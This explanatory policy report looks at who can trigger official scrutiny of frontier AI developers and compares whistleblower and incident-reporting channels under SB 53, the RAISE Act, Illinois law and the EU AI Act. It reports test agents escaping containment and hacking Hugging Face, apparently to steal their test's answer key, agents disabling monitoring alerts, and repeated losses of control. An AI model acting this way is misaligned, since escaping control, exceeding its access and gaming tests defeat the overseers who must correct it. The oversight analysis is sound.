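# Who should be able to trigger official scrutiny of dangerous AI development

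## How does an official investigation of an AI developer begin?

Governments investigate AI developers with much the same tools they use on banks and drug makers. A regulator, an attorney general or a court demands documents or testimony, and a company that refuses risks a penalty. Such an inquiry is official scrutiny. Its trigger is the act that starts it or obliges an official to decide whether to start it. The most common trigger is an official's own decision to investigate.

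Legal systems have also shared that power with other people. Standing, the legal right to bring a particular case, usually requires a personal injury, but some countries relax that rule and let people sue in the public interest. Governments also pay informants whose information leads to a sanction, and some courts and agencies treat an ordinary letter from anybody as a formal request to act. All three practices are older than modern AI. Whether any of them suits frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, depends on how investigations of those companies start now.

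Official investigations of AI developers start with little information. A developer trains and tests a model on its own computers, often long before release, and during that period only employees, contractors and outside evaluators with access are in a position to see it misbehave. The government normally has no such access. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no broad requirement in US law that developers disclose dangerous model behaviour before it has done concrete harm. Existing duties apply only after particular kinds of harm. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material to investors, and all fifty states require notice when a breach exposes certain personal data. A developer that sees something alarming in a test may not have to notify anyone if there is no breach,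 effect on investors or injured consumer. This was the law in mid-September 2026. In October a White House task force announced an industry-wide mandate to report incidents immediately, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026).

Information that reaches an agency competes with the agency's other work. Agencies have few investigators, most enforcement statutes permit them to act but don't require it, and a lead that nobody pursues leaves little record.

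### Police patrols and fire alarms

The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz introduced the standard terms for this problem in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), a paper about how the US Congress oversees federal agencies. Scholars had complained that Congress neglected oversight, and McCubbins and Schwartz replied that the scholars had looked for only one form of it. In "police patrol" oversight, officials choose a sample of activity to inspect on their own initiative, read documents, and hold hearings, aiming to find and discourage violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, officials set up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups watch for violations and complain, then respond to the complaints.

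McCubbins and Schwartz thought legislators had good reasons to prefer alarms to patrols. A patrol spends most of its time on conduct that nobody objects to, and still examines only a small share of what goes on. An alarm system shifts the work of watching to people with a stake in the outcome, and directs officials to violations that someone objects to.

The distinction between alarms and patrols also applies to agencies and the companies they regulate. An alarm system relies on people close to a problem being able to notice it, as a factory's neighbours can when it pollutes their river. But outsiders can't observe an unreleased AI model inside a company's own network unless it gets out, and employees who might report a problem have to consider their jobs and confidentiality agreements. Under a patrol system, an inspector with legal powers can get access that outsiders lack, but has to know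 which of a great many tests and logs to ask for.

### Four strengths of trigger

Alarms also differ in what happens after somebody pulls them. Take an engineer who finds that her company's test models keep switching off their monitoring software, and who wants a public authority to look into it. The law could give her any of four rights, from weakest to strongest:

1. A right to submit a report. She may write to the agency, and the agency has to accept what she sends. An official may then act on it, file it or forget it.
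2. A right to a reasoned answer. The agency has a duty to answer her with a decision and its reasons, usually by a deadline. It can still refuse, but somebody has to read the report and put a name to the refusal.
3. A right to have a refusal reviewed. If the agency declines to act, she can ask a court or another independent body to examine the decision and, if the reasons are bad, to send it back.
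4. A right to bring the case oneself. She goes to court against the company directly, and the agency's reluctance no longer stops her.

Each step up the scale leaves less discretion to the gatekeeper, the official or body that decides which reports go forward. It also means that a worthless report takes more time to deal with, since an agency can discard a bad letter in a minute, while a bad lawsuit occupies a judge and a defendant for months.

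Relaxed standing belongs at the top of this scale because it lets an outsider bring a case even if the responsible agency disagrees. Ordinary informant rewards belong at the bottom, since the informant can only submit information and hope that officials use it. Qui tam is a form of informant reward that belongs at the top, because it lets a private person sue on the government's behalf for a share of the recovery. Letter petitions fall in between, ranking higher if the writer can demand reasons or challenge a refusal.

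### July 2026: who noticed, and who told whom

The fullest public example of how scrutiny of a frontier developer begins involves OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, in what it believed was a sealed environment. The agents escaped onto the open internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the attack lasted roughly two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. The agents were apparently trying to steal the answer key to their own test, according to a letter that the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen colleagues sent to OpenAI the following month.

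Hugging Face's staff detected the intrusion and shut it down days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, KQED reported. Hugging Face also told the FBI, and it publicly disclosed that an autonomous agent had got into internal datasets and credentials. *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI Over ‘Rogue AI’ Hack* (Benzinga, 2026) dates that disclosure to 16 July. OpenAI announced the event on 21 July and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Two days later, the FBI declined to comment, according to *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?* (Combs, 2026).

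The order of events matters because OpenAI was the last to learn of the incident. California's lawyers write that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, days later. A company has little reason to invent such an admission. It also fits a Reuters account, relayed in Deccan Chronicle's *US State Launches Probe into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach*, that OpenAI noticed nothing until well after Hugging Face had contained the threat and the FBI knew of it.

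*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) draws on the company's own technical report of late August to describe several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on in the weeks before the breach. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that the agents had hijacked Hugging Face user accounts and probed the site for weaknesses as early as May. One explanation for the missed signs is the volume of data. In their letter, the attorneys general quoted press interviews with people familiar with OpenAI's training practices, who described several evaluations running at once and producing more data than employees could always keep up with. If that is right, some insiders who might have raised an alarm did not know there was anything to report.

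### August to November: from a letter to a lawsuit

The first official move to become public was the fifteen-state letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dated 3 August. The signatories wrote that their facts were "based on public reporting", and they cited news stories, a technical timeline published by Hugging Face and OpenAI's own blog post. They cited no insider's report, though insiders had plainly talked to the journalists.

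A letter of this kind cannot by itself compel a company to do anything. The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve eleven categories of material, including records of the intrusion and of any earlier unauthorised access by its models, and warned that a court could impose sanctions for lost evidence if litigation followed. They asked the company to halt the type of test that had gone wrong until it could show that it had such tests under control. They also demanded that OpenAI not punish anyone there for protected whistleblowing, which suggests that they hoped to hear from insiders later. On 24 August, three weeks after the letter, one of the fifteen, the Alabama Attorney General (2026), announced a subpoena, which is a legally binding demand for information.

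California had not signed the letter, but its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September, after the attack (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). Unlike most of his colleagues, Bonta already had a connection to the company. *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), from the trade newsletter Shopifreaks, summarises a Politico story and reports that he had cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring a year earlier. In return, OpenAI accepted a binding agreement that included security commitments, among them an internal committee to review the safety of each model. The newsletter also quotes Bonta as saying that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". The agreement was a first step toward routine oversight because it gave the state a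 standing reason to watch OpenAI. Even so, the formal investigation came only after the attack was public knowledge.

At the end of September, California Attorney General Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI. *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) describes it as part of a continuing inquiry into incidents involving the company's models. In a dispute over OpenAI's response, the state's lawyers said the company answered the office's subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI did tell the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

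Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November in San Francisco Superior Court under two general laws, neither written for AI. The first is California's unfair competition law, which bans unlawful, unfair or deceptive business practices. The state contends that OpenAI told customers and the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while it knew that its safeguards were inadequate. The second ground is public nuisance, an old doctrine that lets officials go to court to stop conduct that endangers the community at large. The state argues that the testing itself is a nuisance because it puts any computer connected to the internet at risk. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works, give up profits from the practices in question and pay civil penalties.

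The state's lawyers make these allegations "on information and belief", and no court has yet ruled on them. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to stronger safeguards, a new framework for spotting agents that depart from the company's instructions, and the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July. He said OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general's office.

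The choice of grounds matters for other cases. A deception claim requires a promise that the developer broke. OpenAI had said a good deal in public about its safeguards, which could support such a claim, but it would be harder to bring one against a developer that had said nothing. A nuisance claim requires a danger to the public, which is much easier to argue once an outside company has been the victim.

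One legal nonprofit has gone further and filed its own suit against OpenAI, alleging that the breach violated California's computer crime law, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) on Bot Mutiny, a blog that tracks such incidents. OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

### Why California's AI law did not apply

California already had a frontier AI law, SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, among other duties. But Politico found that the intrusion fell outside existing disclosure and enforcement rules, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

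On 21 August, OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation, and to conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. The request indicates that a developer did not have to report it if a model it had not yet released broke into another company. Hugging Face's chief executive had called for compulsory disclosure of such hacks on 3 August.

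The general rules that Merken and Scarcella list would have done little better. The four-day rule for reporting material incidents applies to companies with publicly traded shares, and in August the press was still describing OpenAI as heading for a stock market listing. Breach notification laws are aimed mainly at organisations that lose personal data, so the duty to report an intrusion like this one would tend to fall on Hugging Face, which had already disclosed it.

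### The federal and European inquiries

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has not explained exactly why it launched its inquiry in the summer of 2026. It confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, but declined to say more, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, placed the inquiry in the context of growing scrutiny of security incidents that the companies had not previously disclosed. Curi connected it to a series of cases in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests.

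The FTC sent the subpoenas on 14 October. Each ran to more than fifty pages and asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Marketing materials are relevant to an inquiry about escaped agents because the FTC polices unfair and deceptive practices. Like California, it therefore has an interest in comparing what a company promised with what it did. Some critics think the choice of targets was political, a charge that is part of the wider question of who controls a reporting channel.

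Anthropic disclosed, shortly after OpenAI, that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three outside organisations. Both companies then voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI Act. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The office had held its enforcement powers only since 2 August. By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January.

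The Commission's power to go further is contested. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development, and Barry Scannell, a lawyer at the firm William Fry, told Euronews that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escaped test agent as a product in service. An unnamed Commission official answered that the office would not enforce the law during testing, but that the law applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, which the official said had happened with Hugging Face. On that reading, Hugging Face raised the alarm, and its European customers also gave the Commission its claim to jurisdiction.

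### What set off each step

| Date in 2026 | Official step | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| July | The FBI receives a report | Hugging Face detects the intrusion |
| Summer | The FTC opens an inquiry | Not public; reporters point to the security incidents |
| 3 August | Fifteen attorneys general write to OpenAI | News reports and the two companies' own publications |
| 24 August | Alabama issues a subpoena | The same facts, after the joint letter |
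| September | California opens an investigation and serves a subpoena | The attack, by then widely known |
| October | The FTC sends subpoenas | Its own inquiry |
| October | The AI Office requests information | Voluntary documents that it found insufficient |
| 16 November | California sues | Its own inquiry, including what it calls stonewalling |

Only the first row records a report to an authority by someone with direct knowledge, and it was the weakest kind of report, because the FBI was free to act on it or not. The states acted on what they read. As far as the public record shows, nobody used a channel that required an official to respond. Publicity had the effect that a stronger trigger might have had, because the story was extraordinary and its corporate victim was named and willing to talk.

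If Hugging Face had not noticed the July attack, OpenAI would probably not have known that month that it had anything to announce. The press would have had no story, and the fifteen attorneys general would have had no public record to write from. The attack also prompted the searches behind most of what came out later, including the earlier probing in May, further intrusions that outside researchers traced to agents apparently linked to OpenAI, and the figure of more than 80 losses of control. Anthropic's disclosure came within days of OpenAI's, which suggests but does not prove a connection.

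Some of this might have surfaced anyway. A later review could have found the warning signs in OpenAI's records, but the company would then have had to decide whether to tell anyone, with no clear legal duty to do so. Other victims might have complained, although Hugging Face, as a technology company, is better placed than most to recognise and stop an automated attack. The attorneys general mention four other services that the agent entered with logins it had found online, but they don't mention any of the four raising an alarm. Bot Mutiny reports that the independent experts who advise the Commission on the AI Act have also raised the broader concern that many incidents may go unreported.

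Other incidents had no outside victim. California's lawyers describe a swarm of experimental agents that compromised OpenAI's infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. In early October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Only the company or somebody who worked with its systems could have revealed either event. When OpenAI made its October report, it was already under investigation in several jurisdictions, so it had more reason than usual to disclose problems before someone else did.

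## Who can report a danger at an AI company today, and who must answer?

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that give people a place to report a danger, and the European Union has several channels under its AI Act. The Californian and European channels are open now, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027. Officials in all four places must accept reports, but hardly any of them must reply. In California, a company has a clearer duty than the state to answer the company's staff when they report a danger.

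The engineer in the earlier example found that her company's test models keep switching off their monitoring software. What she can safely do depends on her job and on whom she tells.

### California's route for employees

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, gives special protection to a "covered employee", defined as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This plainly includes a safety researcher, but probably not an engineer who runs the computing cluster and finds a problem in a log, because the definition depends on what an employee is responsible for, not on what she knows.

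SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's September 2025 bill analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)*, lists their removal among the changes legislators made to meet opponents' concerns. Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025) also faults late amendments for narrowing who is eligible. Excluding contractors leaves out many of the outside evaluators who test unreleased models, since they often work under contract.

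A covered employee may report a violation of SB 53, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety that results from a catastrophic risk. The statute defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than fifty people, or to more than a billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe what she reports, so she is still protected if she makes an honest and sensible mistake.

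California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of the law. SB 53 also protects covered employees who report dangers that may be legal. Other employees, such as the cluster engineer, have only the general law. It would protect her if she reported that her employer had hidden an incident it had a duty to disclose. But if the company had broken no rule, neither law would protect her for reporting that its models were dangerous.

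SB 53 protects a report only if it goes to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who has the authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list leaves out the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that collects incident reports under the same law, so an employee who used that agency's form would have to rely on section 1102.5 for protection. It also leaves out journalists, so SB 53 did not protect insiders who talked to the press about OpenAI's testing in the summer of 2026.

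A covered employee can also call the attorney general's whistleblower hotline. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the attorney general must refer calls to the appropriate authority for review and possible investigation, and must keep the caller's identity confidential during the initial review. SB 53 does not entitle the caller to learn what the authority decided.

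If the company retaliates, she has a good position in court. Once she shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A judge can grant temporary relief during the case, must consider the chilling effect on her colleagues, and can award her attorney's fees if she wins. SB 53 does not offer a financial reward for reporting.

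The law requires only the company to answer a report. A large frontier developer, meaning one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, must give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. It must send the person who used the channel a monthly update on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except that an officer or director accused in a report need not be shown it. This could work well in a company whose board wants to know about problems, but in other companies the employee may get monthly updates while the danger goes unaddressed.

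### California's route for everyone else

Members of the public, as well as developers, can confidentially report critical safety incidents to California's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), through a portal linked from its web page *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. SB 53 requires the form to cover the date of the incident, why it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short description, and whether it involved a developer's internal use of a model.

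Outsiders will find it hard to explain why an incident qualifies. Three of the law's four categories require actual harm:

- somebody steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and death or injury follows;
- a developer loses control of a model and death or injury follows;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.

The remaining category covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially greater catastrophic risk. An outsider would rarely see this happen. These definitions help explain why the Hugging Face intrusion, which injured nobody, fell outside the reporting rules.

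The engineer's discovery is a borderline case of a critical safety incident under SB 53. Her models disabled their monitoring, but someone would have to judge whether they used deception and whether the test prompted them to do it. Her employer would make that judgement first, because under SB 53 developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it.

Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services "shall review" reports from developers but "may review" reports from members of the public, so officials could leave every public report unread without violating the law. That makes the portal an example of the weakest of the four triggers, a bare right to submit. There is a reasonable case for treating the two groups differently, since developers know their own systems and a form open to everyone could fill up with minor complaints, such as chatbots being rude. But the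 law could have required the office to take a quick first look at each public report.

The office also has little power to act on what it reads. It can pass a report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or another state agency, but only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. Outsiders can't easily check how officials handle reports. CalMatters (2025) found that the contents are exempt from public records requests, and that even legislators may get redacted versions where companies assert trade secrets.

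### Penalties, and what changed in 2026

SB 53 caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill set it at $10 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The penalty applies to large frontier developers that fail to publish required documents, make misleading statements about catastrophic risk, fail to report an incident, or break their own published safety frameworks. For the smallest company in that class, the maximum for one violation is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents, but the penalty clause doesn't mention them.

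When OpenAI asked California on 21 August to extend the law to models still in training or testing, legislators had ten days left in their session. AB 1405 and SB 813 were the most discussed frontier AI measures that year. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes them as creating a state-recognised system of AI audits carried out by independent verification organisations. The Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) summarises other new laws, on subjects such as workplace surveillance, medical decisions, deepfakes and gene synthesis. One of the session's laws lets a child harmed by a companion chatbot sue, or a parent sue on the child's behalf. WilmerHale found that the rest leave enforcement to state agencies and the attorney general.

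California is still working out how to run SB 53. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, lists how to triage incident information among the design choices that will shape the system for years. Depending on that choice, "may review" could mean that a trained analyst reads the reports or that nobody does.

A provision of SB 53 could reduce what California learns from developers. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal reporting rule as an acceptable substitute for the state's, even if the federal rule doesn't require reports to California. If the incident-reporting mandate that the White House task force announced in October led to such a rule, and the office accepted it, developers could satisfy SB 53 by reporting only to the federal government.

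### New York and Illinois

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily rewritten version in March 2026. The original protected employees, contractors, subcontractors and corporate officers who reported safety concerns to the developer or the state attorney general. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the rewrite removed these protections from the act.

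New York insiders still have section 740 of the state's Labor Law, a general whistleblower statute. It protects employees and many individual contractors who report a violation of the law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. As written, it covers more people than SB 53 and doesn't require a danger on the scale of fifty casualties. Workers generally have to make a good-faith effort to tell their employer first, with exceptions for cases such as imminent danger.

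The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will send reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. As in California, the office must review developers' incident reports and may review those from the public. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred. If they follow a federal substitute, they must send New York a copy of whatever they send the federal government. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and the act creates no right for private people to sue. The department can write detailed rules without going back to the legislature, probably including rules on how its staff handle reports from the public.

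Illinois followed when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, defines a covered employee almost exactly as California does, and officials again "may review" what the public sends. Akerman, a law firm that analysed the bill shortly before the signing, says it protects covered employees from retaliation if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation. According to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50, the bill also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect good-faith reports of violations. The penalties match New York's, and private individuals again get no right to sue.

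Illinois's law improves on California's in two ways. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the emergency management agency and the attorney general together, so the official who can sue learns of it at once. And from 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gets all the material reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes, and must describe any material departure from the law's requirements. The company must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report. Because the audit happens every year whether or not anyone reports a problem, it doesn't depend on an employee risking her job. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and the auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework, which may have missed the danger.

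Congress could also override all three state laws. According to Cooley, the White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

### The European Union's four channels

Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, the national body that polices AI products. The authority must take complaints into account in its work and handle them under its own procedures, but the Act doesn't entitle the complainant to a decision with reasons. The article also leaves a gap for frontier AI because it directs complaints to national authorities, while the Act gives the Commission, acting through its AI Office, the exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models.

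Article 89 lets one group of outsiders, "downstream providers", complain to the AI Office about a model's developer. A downstream provider is a company that builds an AI system on somebody else's model. Its complaint must explain the facts, the provisions involved and why it believes the developer broke them. Such companies may notice a model behaving strangely, but they see only the models that developers have supplied to them. A victim such as Hugging Face would qualify only if it had also built a system on the model it was complaining about.

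Under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk across the EU or meets the conditions for the Act's stricter rules on systemic risk. The Commission may then demand information and evaluate the model. The panel's expertise makes its alerts harder to ignore than an ordinary complaint, but the Commission still decides whether to investigate.

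Insiders have a separate channel, an encrypted whistleblower tool that the AI Office opened in November 2025 for people with a professional connection to a model's developer. They can submit reports in any official EU language and answer follow-up questions without giving their names. Since 2 August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report violations of the AI Act. The directive covers far more people than SB 53, including contractors, shareholders, trainees, job applicants and former staff.

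The directive also requires the authorities that member states designate to answer reports. They must normally acknowledge a report within seven days and tell the reporter within three months, or six in justified cases, what they have done or plan to do, and why. A person who reports to the AI Office gets the same protection from retaliation, but the Office does not have the same statutory deadlines for replying.

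For frontier AI, the directive has two further limits. First, it protects reports about breaches of EU law, and Scannell and the Commission official disagreed in the Hugging Face case about whether the AI Act applies to a model still in testing. An insider with reasonable grounds to think the Act applied would keep her protection even if she was wrong. Second, an engineer with a Californian employment contract can send a report to Brussels, but she would struggle to enforce a European ban on dismissal in an American court.

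### The federal bill

The United States has no federal whistleblower law written for AI. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, with a companion bill in the House. It would protect employees and independent contractors who tell their employer, a federal regulator or Congress about a security weakness, a violation of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from AI. A worker who faced retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor and, if the department took too long, go to federal court. The bill would also bar companies from making workers waive these rights.

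The bill would close the two largest gaps in SB 53 by covering contractors and workers with a wider range of job duties. It would not require an agency to act on the reports it receives. Congress had not passed the bill by the summer of 2026, when Akerman judged that no federal law on generative AI appeared imminent.

### The channels side by side

The table includes the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of investment markets, because OpenAI employees turned to it in 2024.

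| Channel | Who may report | About what | Protection from retaliation | Payment | Must anyone answer? | Right to have a refusal reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California attorney general | Covered employees | Catastrophic danger; breach of SB 53 | Yes | No | No, but hotline calls must reach the right authority | None in SB 53 |
| Internal channel at a large developer in California | Covered employees | Same | Yes | No | Yes: the company, monthly | None |
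| California Office of Emergency Services | Anyone | Critical safety incidents | General labour law only | No | No | None in SB 53 |
| New York, from 2027 | Anyone | Critical safety incidents | General labour law only | No | No | None in the RAISE Act |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Anyone | Critical safety incidents | Employees | No | No reply owed to the public | No private right to sue |
| EU, Article 85 | Anyone | Any breach of the AI Act | Workers | No | Authority must take it into account | None in the AI Act |
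| EU, Article 89 | Downstream providers | Breach by a model's developer | Not designed for individuals | No | No | None in the AI Act |
| EU, Article 90 | Scientific panel | EU-wide or systemic risk | Not needed | No | No | None in the AI Act |
| EU AI Office whistleblower tool | People who work for or with a developer | Breach of the AI Act | Yes, since August 2026 | No | No statutory deadline | None in the AI Act |
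| SEC | Anyone | Breach of securities law | Employees | Yes, if a large enough penalty follows | No | None if it declines to investigate |

None of the reporting channels designed for AI pays for information or lets a person challenge an official's decision not to act. The only channel that pays is the SEC's, which deals with harm to investors.

### An outsider's attempt: the Midas Project and OpenAI

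The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has twice accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. Its complaints rest on the law's requirement that large developers follow the safety frameworks they publish. An outsider can check compliance by comparing a company's framework with the documents it releases with each new model.

The first accusation came in February 2026 and concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reports that it was the first model OpenAI placed in the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's own system for classifying dangerous abilities. At that level, the framework called for safeguards to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without these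 safeguards.

OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" but said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy in GPT-5.3-Codex. The company also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxies. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, found nothing ambiguous in the documents.

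The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Such a policy protects prosecutors' inquiries and companies that have done nothing wrong, but it also means that a watchdog can't find out whether anyone has read its complaint.

The second accusation, made in September, is easier to check. In May OpenAI had published another document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with the new law. In it, the company promised to rate each new model from one to three in four areas: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no such ratings for the three major releases that followed (a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself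 and GPT-6 Astra).

OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It said the Preparedness Framework, which it had used to evaluate the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models, was still the foundation of its approach, and that the newer document explained how its practices match specific legal requirements. A court might accept that answer for cyberattacks, where OpenAI had published a detailed assessment and put Astra in its highest category. The answer is weaker for loss of control, because the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework contains no assessment of that risk. Two months earlier, OpenAI had lost control of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

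The possible fine is modest. It would be at most $3 million if a court counted one violation for each release, or $12 million if it counted each missing rating separately.

The Midas Project also had no channel that fitted its complaint. The state's incident portal is for critical safety incidents, and a missing rating isn't one. The attorney general's hotline takes tips about violations of any state law, but his office doesn't have to give the caller a decision. SB 53 doesn't let a private group sue for the penalty. When Bonta sued OpenAI in November, he relied on older, general laws. No official answer to either accusation is public.

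On this evidence, outsiders with very few resources can do useful work when a developer has published a specific promise. The Midas Project found a discrepancy that a regulator with a copy of the framework could also have found, and apparently found it first. But this kind of checking depends on what the company chooses to publish, and it would have revealed nothing about the agents that were probing Hugging Face in May.

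### An insider's attempt: OpenAI's confidentiality agreements

In May 2024, before any of these AI laws existed, journalists revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. OpenAI said it would drop the terms and release former employees from them.

The following month, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were of limited use because they concern illegal conduct, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not yet regulated. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

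The letter asked companies to commit not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism of their handling of risk, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation. It also asked them to support open criticism, within the limits of trade secrecy, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed.

SB 53 later made part of this law. It bans contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, and requires large companies to provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. It covers dangerous but legal conduct, the letter's central concern, but only if the danger is catastrophic and only for staff with certain duties. It gives independent organisations no role and does not protect someone who goes public as a last resort.

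In July 2024 whistleblowers from OpenAI complained to the SEC about the company's employee agreements. Their letter, obtained by *The Washington Post*, alleged that the agreements required staff to get OpenAI's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to waive their right to a whistleblower reward. An SEC rule forbids hindering anyone from reporting a possible securities law violation to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones. OpenAI responded that its policies protected employees' right to make such disclosures, and that it had already removed the non-disparagement terms from its exit paperwork.

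The complaint concerned the conditions under which someone could report a dangerous model, not a dangerous model itself. The employees had to present it as a securities matter because that was the field with a strong rule and an agency to enforce it. The SEC investigates in private and does not have to tell complainants what it concludes. The concession the public can see, OpenAI's retreat on its exit agreements, came after press coverage and before the SEC complaint became known.

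The 2024 case is encouraging in that some insiders spoke without specific protection. At least one of the letter's signatories, Daniel Kokotajlo, had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement even though he expected to lose his equity. But most of these insiders had already left. Former employees can describe a company's habits and contracts, but they can't report on tests that are currently running.

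### How many reports have arrived?

The first official figures are due in 2027. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to report anonymised, combined information on critical safety incidents each year from 1 January 2027. The attorney general must do the same for reports from covered employees. New York's first report is due in 2028, and Illinois's by January 2029.

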